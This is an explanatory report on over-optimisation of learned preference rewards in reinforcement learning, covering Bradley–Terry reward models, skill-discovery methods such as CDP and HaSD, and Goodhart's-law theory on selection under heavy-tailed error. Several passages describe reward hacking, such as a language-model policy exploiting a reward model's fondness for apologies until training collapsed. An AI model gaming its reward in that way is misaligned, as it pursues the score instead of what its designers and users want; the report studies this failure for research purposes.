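# Over-optimising a learned preference reward when exploration is confined to high-reward regions

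## What is a learned preference reward, and what does it mean to over-optimise it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns by trial and error to increase its reward, a numerical score of how well it is doing. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a rule for calculating that score. In preference-based reward learning, people instead compare examples of the agent's behaviour, and engineers fit a function to their answers. This function, the learned reward, stands in for what people want while the agent trains.

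Some methods also use the learned reward to decide where the agent may explore. They steer it towards high-scoring situations to try to keep it away from useless or harmful behaviour. But the scores contain errors, and an agent that strongly optimises for them may find behaviour that wrongly scores high before it finds the behaviour people wanted. Past a certain point, raising the score further makes the behaviour worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

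### States, policies and trajectories

Suppose a small wheeled robot moves around a room with a charging dock in one corner, a glass table in the middle and an open staircase at the far end. The robot's state at any moment is its position, heading and speed. It takes an action, such as turning left or driving forward, and the physics of the room determines the next state. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can involve chance, such as driving forward 70% of the time and turning left otherwise. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short stretch of a trajectory is a segment, or clip.

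Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, give the standard formal version, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

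r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The robot and the room supply most of these ingredients, but the reward has to come from people. An engineer might try "one point per metre travelled, minus a hundred for falling downstairs", but this reward has no penalty for breaking a glass table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise when either job is done well, but it is far from clear how to express that judgement as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

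### From comparisons to scores

Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people for judgements instead of formulas. Their system showed a person two clips, each one to two seconds long, and the person said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. A neural network scored each step of each clip, and R was the sum of a clip's scores.

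The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two totals into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Suppose the robot steers round the table towards the dock in clip A, and the network's scores add up to 2.0. In clip B it spins on the spot, and the scores add up to 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.50 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

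At first the network's scores are arbitrary. Training adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Answers that the model thought unlikely therefore pull hardest on the scores. For a tie, the loss gives half weight to each answer. Over a whole set of comparisons it is

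loss = −Σ [ μ(A) ln P(A preferred) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred) ]

where μ(A) and μ(B) are 1 and 0 for a clear choice of A, and ½ each for a tie. Language models use the same formula. The clip becomes a written response to a prompt, and the network that scores it usually goes by the name of reward model.

The formula uses only the difference between total scores, so adding 5 to every step's score leaves all predicted preferences between clips of equal length unchanged. The scores have no natural zero, and a score of 0.8 means nothing until someone fixes a scale, which complicates any method that needs a cut-off.

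The comparisons also constrain the rewards of individual states only through each clip's total. A two-step clip scored 3 and −1 has the same total as one scored 1 and 1, so a single comparison can't distinguish them. Enough varied clips reduce the ambiguity, but a state can still get credit that belongs to neighbouring states. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this sometimes helps. With 1,400 simulated labels, their robots did slightly better than robots trained on the task's own reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. The same effect could give a high score to the top of the stairs if many good trajectories happen to pass it on the way to the dock.

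### Why the learned reward is only a proxy

The true reward is the score that would express exactly what people want, and nobody observes it outside simulations. The learned reward is a proxy for it, and it can be wrong because the labels are few, noisy, or drawn from the wrong regions.

Human judgement is expensive, so labels cover a tiny share of what an agent does. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, covering under 1% of the agent's interactions. Training on these labels came close to training on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, but having so few labels can still be damaging. Yang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry rewards for two tasks with a simulated walking robot and compared them with the true reward. The learned scores bunched in the middle of the range and missed much of the true reward's structure,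 and policies that relied on them earned substantially less. Yang and colleagues use this comparison to motivate their own method, which has no reward model, so they had reason to pick tasks where the problem shows.

Noise in preference labels is easier to document. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 73.9% when the first judgement was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". The group is small, but the difference is in the expected direction, since close calls are more likely to flip. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automated error-finding tool over five public preference datasets. It flagged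 between 1.44% and 47.77% of the labels. A flagged label looks suspicious but isn't necessarily wrong, so I would not read the upper figure as an error rate.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some disagreement but assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in quality grows. People sometimes choose the wrong answer even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. This kind of noise tends to average out as labels accumulate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 300,000 simulated comparisons with 33.6% of the labels flipped by chance. More data still improved the results, in roughly the same pattern as with clean labels. An error that many labellers share is worse, because collecting more of the same labels reinforces it.

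Poor coverage means that the labelled comparisons do not represent the states the agent visits or could visit. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that reward learning typically assumes the human's input covers everything that matters for the task. Suppose all the clips of our robot come from its first hour, when it mostly moved around near the dock, and no one has compared a clip that includes the stairs. The network will still score the stairs, by extrapolating from whatever features they share with the rest of the room.

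When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the learned reward for the video game Pong captured just part of the task. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, a high proxy score goes along with real quality, but strong optimisation moves the policy into regions that the training data barely represented, where superficial features can dominate the score.

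### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Measuring the damage requires some access to the true reward. This is easy in a simulator, where researchers can hide the true score from the agent during training and check it afterwards. Open-ended tasks such as answering questions have no such score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large fixed model, called the gold reward model, as the true reward. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and measured the outcome with the gold model.

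This arrangement is cheap and repeatable, but the gold model is itself a learned reward with its own errors. Such experiments show how far a proxy departs from a better-informed model, but they can't detect mistakes that both models share with the human labellers.

Over-optimisation is usually described as a case of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the idea to work that Goodhart published in 1984. The adage doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much. Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation more precisely, as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

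Suppose training raises the robot's learned reward from 0.5 to 0.7 and its true reward from 0.5 to 0.6. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but the robot did get better, so this is not yet over-optimisation. It becomes over-optimisation if further training raises the learned reward to 0.9 while the true reward falls to 0.4. The learned reward rises throughout, so someone tracking only that would miss the decline.

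"Optimising" here includes best-of-n sampling as well as reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Even without training, a large n selects strongly for high learned reward. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with both methods, and fitted curves to the rise and fall of the gold score.

### How far has the policy moved?

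The horizontal axis of those curves measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point, called the reference policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised policy from the reference policy. It is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's probability under the optimised policy by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the outcome's probability under the reference policy, then adding up the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

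At a junction in the room, suppose the reference policy turns left half the time and right half the time. After training, the robot turns left 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

An unchanged policy would have a KL divergence of 0, and one that always turned left would have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence is much larger when a policy shifts towards behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy had turned left only once in a hundred times, a shift to turning left 90% of the time would give a divergence of about 3.8 nats.

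Many training methods subtract a penalty for this distance, so that the policy maximises

expected learned reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL coefficient λ (β in many papers) sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the behaviour that people labelled, where the learned reward should be most reliable. But the divergence measures only the size of a change, so in the even-handed junction above it is 0.37 nats whether the left turn leads to the dock or to the stairs.

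### A reward model that favoured apologies

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a case of over-optimisation in a language model. Their reward model learned from preference data to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, which nobody had intended. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned this pattern and kept exploiting it for inflated rewards until the training run collapsed.

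They do not say why apologies scored well. Perhaps the preferred responses in the data included many polite refusals, but that is a guess. They also do not report how often the policy apologised or how far its scores rose, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The case is useful because the error was so ordinary. A reward model that slightly overrates apologies might well pass a test on held-out comparisons, and it does little harm until optimisation makes apologetic responses common. Huang and colleagues list other features that policies have exploited in the same way, including length, markdown formatting and emojis.

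### When the score also draws the boundary

In the apology case, the learned reward only graded what the policy produced. When exploration is confined to high-reward regions, the learned reward also determines where the agent explores. For instance, *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) has an agent look for new behaviours in the states whose learned reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is at or above a chosen cut-off. In this report, τ is the cut-off, and the high-reward region is the set of states that pass it.

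This would work well if the scores were accurate. The robot could try many movements around the dock and the open floor without experimenting on the stairs. But a flawed score can wrongly include or exclude a state. If τ is 0.8 and the top of the stairs has a learned reward of 0.85, the region includes a dangerous place. A state like this, which is inside the region although its true reward is low, is a false inclusion. A safe passage behind the table with a score of 0.6 is a false exclusion, and the robot may never discover that it is useful.

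A high score also doesn't mean that people have labelled anything nearby. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour, whereas a cut-off on the learned reward admits any state that scores well, including one that does so only because the network extrapolated badly. Designers confine exploration to keep out bad behaviour, but they set the boundary using the same fallible score. How much protection confinement still gives depends on where the score's errors lie and whether exploring inside the region leads the agent towards them.

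## How do methods confine an agent to states the learned reward rates highly?

Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP) is a method for skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a repertoire of behaviours before it has a task. A robot that can already move in many ways should need less practice to learn a new task.

### Why skill discovery needs guidance

A skill is a policy with an extra input, a code z. Changing the code changes the behaviour, so one network can hold many skills. The agent has no task reward at this stage, so designers have to pay it for something else. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, paid it for skills that are easy to tell apart. Their system draws a code at random at the start of each episode, and the agent follows that skill throughout. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from each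 state the probability q(z|s) that skill z produced it. The agent earns

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that code. With ten equally likely codes, a state to which the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 earns ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. A state that all ten skills visit equally often earns about 0. On average, this payment is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill.

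With this reward alone, a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, and also to flip and fall over. The formula rewards falling as much as running if the discriminator recognises both equally well. Our wheeled robot would earn a high reward for driving down the stairs, because the bottom is unusually easy to recognise. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a cheetah robot that learns to roll in all directions because rolling adds variety.

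Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, divided the ground into cells and recorded which ones a simulated four-legged robot visited. In one task, only the northern quarter of the plane counted as safe. Of the cells visited under METRA, a recent method that rewards skills for travelling far in different directions, 20.4% were safe. In a Half-Cheetah task where half the line was safe, the figure was 48%. Both figures are close to the safe share of the space, as one would expect from exploration that ignores safety.

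### How CDP finds its region

CDP builds on *Explore, Discover and Learn* (EDL, 2020), which splits skill discovery into three stages. The agent first explores and collects states. The system then assigns skill codes to different parts of that collection, and finally trains a policy to reach the part each code stands for. EDL separates the stages because earlier methods tended to reinforce behaviours they had already found instead of reaching new states.

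The separation also gives designers a convenient point of control. The skills depend on which states enter the middle stage, so if all those states come from one corner of a room, every code will stand for somewhere in that corner. Hussonnois and colleagues choose the states with a learned reward, in a loop:

1. The agent moves around and stores the states it visits.
2. People compare pairs of clips from the store, and a network fits a reward to their answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
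3. The system rescales the learned reward and keeps every stored state that scores at least τ. This is its current high-reward region.
4. An encoder–decoder network divides the region among the skill codes. The encoder maps each state to one of a fixed number of codes, and the decoder estimates how likely each state is under a given code, written q(s|z).
5. The agent explores again, for a reward that draws it towards the region and spreads its skills out there.
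6. People label new clips, and the loop returns to step 2.

When exploration ends, the agent learns its final skills from the decoder alone. The reward for skill z in state s is log q(s|z), so the reward is highest in states to which the decoder assigns high probability given z.

The region is roughly defined at first. Hussonnois and colleagues expect it to become more precise as the loop repeats, because later clips come increasingly from highly rated states. They argue that this makes better use of each label.

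The region is a filtered list of states the agent has already visited, and nothing overrides the agent's actions if it heads elsewhere, so "confining" is slightly misleading. The robot may well have to go near the stairs, and someone may have to compare a clip of it there, before the network learns to score the stairs low. CDP therefore restricts the skills the agent ends up with more than it restricts the agent's behaviour during training.

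The rescaling in step 3 also makes the region sensitive to extreme scores. Suppose it maps the lowest score in the store to 0 and the highest to 1. If the raw scores run from 0 to 10, a cut-off of 0.8 keeps states that score 8 or more. If a new round of training then gives one state a raw score of 20 and leaves the others unchanged, the same cut-off keeps only states that score 16 or more. The region shrinks to that single state, even if the learned reward overrates it.

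### What the agent earns while it explores

During exploration, skill z earns the following reward in state s:

r̂(s) − log ρ_z(s) + log q(s | z)

Here r̂(s) is the learned reward. The density ρ_z(s) measures how often the skill already visits the state, so subtracting its logarithm encourages the skill to visit new states. The last term, for diversity, rewards each skill for visiting its own share of the region, because the decoder has trained only on states that passed the cut-off.

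The first two terms come from *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019). That method trains the agent until its state visits match a target distribution, p*(s). The agent's reward is log p*(s) − log ρ(s), and CDP replaces log p*(s) with the learned reward. If these two terms acted alone, and the agent could reach every state equally easily, its visits would settle in proportion to exp(r̂(s)). With scores between 0 and 1, the best state would receive only e (about 2.7) times as many visits as the worst, which is a weak preference for high-reward states.

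Suppose that τ is 0.8 and the space in front of the dock scores 0.95. A skill already spends 10% of its visits there, so the first two terms sum to 0.95 − ln 0.10, or about 3.3. The top of the stairs has a mistaken score of 0.85 and has received 1% of the skill's visits, so the same terms sum to 0.85 − ln 0.01, or about 5.5. The robot gets a higher total at the stairs, although even the flawed reward rates them below the dock. The stairs also pass the cut-off, so one of the codes will probably come to represent them, and the diversity term will then reward that skill for going there. CDP's objective therefore encourages the agent to visit false inclusions.

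CDP therefore uses the learned reward both to limit where the agent explores and to reward what it does there. In one variant, the reward network also supplies the features used to tell skills apart. For a robot with many joints, the raw state is a long list of joint positions and velocities, and skills that differ in this list may be static poses that look much the same to a person. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore feed the encoder–decoder the last hidden layer of the reward network, the numbers from which the network computes its final score. They reason that this layer should capture whatever matters to human preferences.

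This needs no extra training, but it makes the whole system depend on one network. If that network mistakes the edge of the stairs for open floor, the edge can pass the cut-off and receive a high reward, and the features may not distinguish it from floor either. The system has no separately trained component that could catch the mistake.

### What the CDP experiments tested

Hussonnois and colleagues first tried CDP on a simulated agent in a two-dimensional room. The agent starts in the middle, observes only its coordinates and has 100 steps per episode. A formula based on the distance to a goal serves as the true reward.

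In the first test, the researchers replaced exploration with a full set of states from across the room, and replaced the learned reward with the true reward, or oracle. The region selected using the oracle was in the top right corner, near the goal. CDP's skills all went there, while skills from plain EDL spread across the room. This confirms that filtering the states redirects the skills. The test can't show what happens when the filter is faulty, because the oracle is correct by definition.

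In a harder test in the same room, the agent had to explore, and the reward had to be learned from simulated preference labels. Hussonnois and colleagues compared CDP with two versions of state marginal matching. The first had no preference information, which they acknowledge made the comparison unfair. The second received the learned reward but had no high-reward region. CDP had the highest average return under the true reward and visited the goal's corner more. The second version still spread its visits fairly evenly around the room, which fits the weak effect of the reward calculated above. Confining exploration to the high-reward region therefore seems to explain much of CDP's advantage.

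This is CDP's most relevant test for over-optimisation, but it was easy because the room had no hazards. Wrongly including a state in the region could, at worst, send a skill too far from the goal. Average return can also improve while the region still contains some bad states.

The next experiment used Half-Cheetah with its usual reward negated, so that running backwards was preferred. When the system told skills apart by the raw state, the robot learned nothing relevant. With features from the learned reward network, it learned to run backwards at a range of speeds, much as it did when the researchers specified velocity by hand. The paper doesn't say whether the learned reward or the true one defined the boundary. In the two-dimensional room, learned features produced skills similar to those in the opening test, but with noisier paths.

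Hussonnois and colleagues also varied the cut-off, τ. In the room, again with the oracle, a low τ allowed skills that ended far from the goal, while a high τ kept them close to it. Half-Cheetah covered only short distances with a low τ and longer ones with a high τ. Its skills varied most in speed at the intermediate setting of 0.5 and little at either extreme. They suggest about 0.5 for an even spread of skills and a higher value for skills that are more relevant to the task. The sweep involved no hazards, so it does not show which cut-off is safest.

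None of these experiments measured false inclusions. In a simulator, researchers could do so with little extra work by applying the true reward to every state in the region and reporting the share that scores too low. CDP's results establish that a learned reward can steer skill discovery, but not how often it steers skills to the wrong places.

### Safe destinations, unsafe routes

Two years later, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, identified a weakness in CDP that a more accurate reward would not fix. They tested several methods in a round room with four hazardous areas. Simulated labels favoured clips in which the agent travelled far from its starting point and avoided the hazards. CDP found a variety of safe goals, but some of its skills reached them in what the researchers call an unaligned manner, which here means going through hazards.

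The likely reason is that CDP's cut-off is applied to each state separately, and its final training rewards each skill for reaching its assigned states. That last stage treats a hazard on the way like any other unassigned state. In our robot's room, the passage behind the glass table may be a good destination, but the shortest route to it runs through the table, so the robot would break the glass even if the region contained no false inclusions.

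The evidence for this is a plot of the agent's paths, with no count of how many crossed a hazard. It also comes from researchers introducing a replacement for their own earlier method. The finding is still plausible because the mechanism is simple.

Their replacement, HaSD, draws no boundary. It adds the learned reward to a diversity reward at every step:

w × r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The function φ maps each state to a point in an abstract space, and z is now a direction in that space. The agent earns the second part of the reward by moving from s to s′ in the direction its skill specifies. A constraint stops φ from placing two states further apart than they are under a chosen distance measure, so the agent has to move further by that measure to earn more. The weight w, written α in the paper, sets how much preferences count. Hussonnois and colleagues used 0.2 in their main experiments,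 after an initial period at 0 in which the agent explored without labels.

Because HaSD scores every step, a hazard on the route now reduces the agent's reward. But the agent can still gain overall by crossing it. If a step across the stairs has a learned reward of −1 and w is 0.2, the agent loses 0.2. If the step also earns 0.3 for progress in the skill's direction, the agent still gains 0.1. A larger w would prevent this but would also reduce variety. The researchers therefore trained another version that takes w as an input, so that a user can choose the balance after training. It handled values between those it had trained on, but not values outside that range.

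They tested the finished skills on a new task in the hazard room. A controller chose one skill at each step and was rewarded only for reaching a random goal. It had no information about the hazards, so any caution had to come from the skills. The comparison included LSD, the unguided method that supplies HaSD's diversity reward; DIAYN, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues; and two forms of SMERL. SMERL, introduced in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), rewards diversity only when a skill's total reward is close to the best achievable.

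| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Mean hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL, learned reward | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN, no preferences | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD cut the hazard cost by 44% compared with LSD and reached one percentage point fewer of the goals. That is a good trade, although an average cost of 6.7 means that its skills still entered the hazards. SMERL with a learned reward was safer but failed to reach almost a third of the goals, probably because its skills visited less of the room. Oddly, SMERL had a higher hazard cost with the true reward than with a learned one. The paper doesn't explain this, but the true reward in this room also increased with distance travelled, so it did not measure safety alone. The test did not include CDP, so its routes can be compared with HaSD's only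 in pictures.

Nearly all of these results used simulated labels. In one check, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour, fitted a reward to them, and used that reward to generate the training labels. The results were similar to those with the true reward. However, this is an easy case for human labelling, because the researchers were familiar with the task and judged drawings of simple paths.

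Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) later concede in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* that CDP and HaSD often produce many versions of one behaviour, such as running forward, and miss other useful behaviours.

Luan and colleagues multiply the reward for movement by a guidance score w(s) instead of adding the score to it, so movement through a badly rated state earns little reward in any direction. When they tried adding the score, safe cells visited minus unsafe cells visited fell from 1,149 to 354 in a task with four holes in the ground, but only from 1,333 to 1,161 in the task with a safe northern quarter. Yang also re-weights the skill reward, using scores from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data.

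This suggests that addition can be a poor choice where hazards lie between the agent and open ground, but it isn't a test of HaSD. The additive version used a single weight, and the guidance score came from each state's distance to a few labelled examples, with no reward network. Luan and colleagues avoided such a network because they consider reward models unstable when trained on only a few labels.

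### Requiring a high total instead

SMERL sets its requirement on a skill's total reward over an episode. Kumar and colleagues wanted agents that could cope with changes, such as a blocked path, by switching to another good solution. They first train an ordinary agent and treat its highest return as the optimum, R*. Each skill then earns

task reward + c × diversity reward, if its return is at least R* − ε

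task reward alone, otherwise

where c is a fixed weight and ε is the permitted shortfall. If the best return is 100 and ε is 10, a skill that earns 93 gets paid for being different, and a skill that earns 85 has to improve at the task first.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, state the goal as a constrained problem:

maximise the diversity of the set of policies, subject to: value of each policy ≥ α × v*

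A policy's value is its long-run reward, v* is the value of the best policy, and α lies between 0 and 1. The method represents each policy by the average features of the states it visits and measures diversity as the distance to the most similar other policy in the set. During training, the weight on the task reward rises when a policy's value is below the threshold and falls once the policy meets it. One policy is trained only on the task reward, and its value is used as the estimate of v*.

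With α at 0.9, a simulated walker found ten ways to stand, including on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread and while stamping. A lower α gave more variety because more policies qualify. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) described the same trade-off for an earlier version that added policies one at a time.

DOMiNO's experiments also raise a concern about HaSD's use of a fixed weighted sum of task reward and diversity. With such a sum, small changes in the weight made the walker's policies jump from nearly all diversity to nearly all task performance. DOMiNO's adjustable weight gave a smooth range, and SMERL could match its best results only after careful tuning. The comparison covered one standing task and used DOMiNO's own measure of diversity, so a fixed sum may behave better elsewhere, as it did in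 HaSD's hazard room.

Requiring near-optimality is also a drawback in harder settings. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) found that methods of this kind explore too little in robot manipulation, where an arm has to push or flip objects. If the agent rarely finds an alternative solution, the diversity reward has little to reinforce, and the policies may all converge on one approach.

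Unlike CDP's cut-off, a threshold on the total takes account of the route, but it tolerates brief lapses. Suppose the robot's best trip to the dock earns 100 and clipping the glass table lowers the total by 5. A trip that earns 95 passes a threshold of 90 even though the robot breaks the table. CDP would keep the table out of its region if the reward scored the table correctly, but it might still send the robot through the table.

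SMERL and DOMiNO were built for tasks whose reward is known. With a learned reward, DOMiNO's threshold becomes a problem because it is a ratio, so it depends on the reward's zero point, which preference comparisons leave arbitrary. If the best policy averages 1.0 per step and another averages 0.8, the second fails at α = 0.9, which requires 90% of the best average. Adding 1 to every reward raises the averages to 2.0 and 1.8, so the second policy passes. SMERL instead allows a fixed gap ε below the best return, and adding a constant doesn't affect that test when episodes have the same length.

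The other difficulty affects both methods, because each sets its standard by training a policy only to maximise the reward. When the reward is learned, that policy is the one most likely to find an error in it. Suppose that the best real trip to the dock scores 100, but circling at the top of the stairs scores 150 by mistake. DOMiNO's threshold at α = 0.9 is then 135, which no real trip can meet, so training pushes the other policies towards circling too. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Zahavy and colleagues tested for this, because both groups used known task rewards. The closest evidence comes from the HaSD experiments, where scarce labels reduced the performance of SMERL with a learned reward more than that of HaSD. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this to SMERL prioritising the reward when it was a poor fit.

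## Why can choosing highly rated states also choose the reward's errors?

A state can pass a cut-off because people would like it, or because the learned reward overrates it. The score alone doesn't reveal which. To see what a cut-off selects, write the learned reward U of a state as

U = V + X

where V is the true reward and X is the error. Wang and colleagues call the same difference, with the sign reversed, the proxy gap. An overrated state has a positive X and an underrated one has a negative X. The errors may well average zero across all states. They won't average zero among the states with a high U, because a large positive error is one way to get a high U.

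### How selection divides between value and error

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned reward U then has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The top 1% of any normal distribution averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of states by learned reward average about 3.77. On average, half of that, about 1.88, is true reward and the other half is error.

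If the error has a variance of 4 instead, the top 1% average 5.96 by learned reward, of which only 1.19 is true reward. Their average learned reward is therefore higher than with the smaller error variance, although their average true reward is lower.

These figures follow from a regression identity that Gao and colleagues state for reward models:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

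The left side is the average true reward among states whose learned reward is u. The fraction on the right is true reward's share of the total variance, which is 1/2 in the first example and 1/5 in the other. Each extra point of learned reward therefore raises the average true reward by half a point in the first example and a fifth of a point in the other.

The fraction is never negative, so the identity implies that true reward will fall short of the learned reward, but not that it will decline as selection gets stricter. Stricter selection brings smaller gains because extreme states are rare. In the example with equal variances, the average true reward is 1.24 in the top 10%, 1.88 in the top 1% and 2.38 in the top 0.1%. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart. They point out that it can't explain the declines in true performance they measured, so something else must also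 contribute.

When V and X are both normal, correlation between them isn't enough to make true reward fall as the cut-off rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that true reward keeps rising with the cut-off if it varies more than the error, even when the two are correlated. More generally, when V and U are jointly normal, the average of V is a straight-line function of U. So a learned reward that rises with true reward across the whole room also does so at every cut-off.

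Selection still makes the score less informative. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between learned and true reward is 0.71 across all states and about 0.30 within the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign because the true reward of the selected states keeps rising while the correlation falls.

### When a stricter cut-off stops helping

The reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In heavy-tailed data, such as incomes and financial returns, a single extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

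Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed how the average true reward of states with U ≥ t changes as the threshold t rises. They suggest that this could model an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions, which is close to the purpose of a cut-off on the learned reward. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

With light-tailed error, the average true reward rises without limit. The theorem requires that the true reward V has no upper bound and that, for the error X, Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows. This means that an error above t becomes less and less likely to exceed t + 1 as well. Normally distributed errors meet this condition.

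If the error X has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average true reward of the selected states returns to the average across all states. X must be subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The true reward V must also have a much lighter tail than X. Formally, t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) must go to 0 for some p greater than 1.

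Consider two states with true rewards of 2 and 0. If a state needs a learned reward of at least 10 to pass, the better state needs an error of at least 8 and the worse state needs at least 10. If errors are standard normal, the better state is about 80 million times as likely to pass. But if the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, the better state is only (10/8)³, or about 2, times as likely to pass. With these errors, raising the threshold to 100 lowers the ratio to (100/98)³, or about 1.06. Passing is then almost no evidence of higher true reward, because either state needs an enormous error to pass and the two-point difference in true reward barely changes the chance of getting one.

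Kwa and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof by dividing the possible values of V into four ranges:

- Very low values of V are rare, and they need an even larger error to pass.
- Near the middle, the error's tail is so flat that selection leaves the proportions of different values almost unchanged.
- Fairly high values of V need a fairly large error as well, and that combination is less likely than one huge error.
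- Values of V near or above t could pass almost unaided, but they are too rare because V has the lighter tail.

Almost all the selected states therefore come from the middle range, and their average true reward is the same as the average before selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into the paper, describes the same contrast. With normal distributions, a high total most likely combines a fair amount of both value and error. With heavy tails, a high total is nearly all value or nearly all error, and as the threshold rises, the one with the heavier tail becomes more likely to dominate.

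Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with independent true value and error, for n up to 65,536. In most runs, the true value's standard deviation was twice the error's. The selected sample's true value kept rising with n when the error was normally distributed, but with several heavier-tailed errors it usually rose at first and then began to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to average, as a commenter on the blog post objected. For our robot, a return to average would mean that the states in the region were no better than states picked at random from the room, so confinement would no longer protect it.

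### High accuracy does not rule this out

Rewards in real systems usually have limits, as CDP's do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied selection based on the sum of a true goal, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an independent error. When the error was exponentially distributed, the goal's average rose as selection became stricter, then levelled off. When the error followed a power law, which has a heavier tail, the average rose, then fell sharply and ended where it would have been without selection.

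In the power-law illustration, the error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the goal's. The overall correlation between measure and goal was therefore above 0.9999, and a test of average accuracy would have found almost no error. Very strict selection still undid all the gains.

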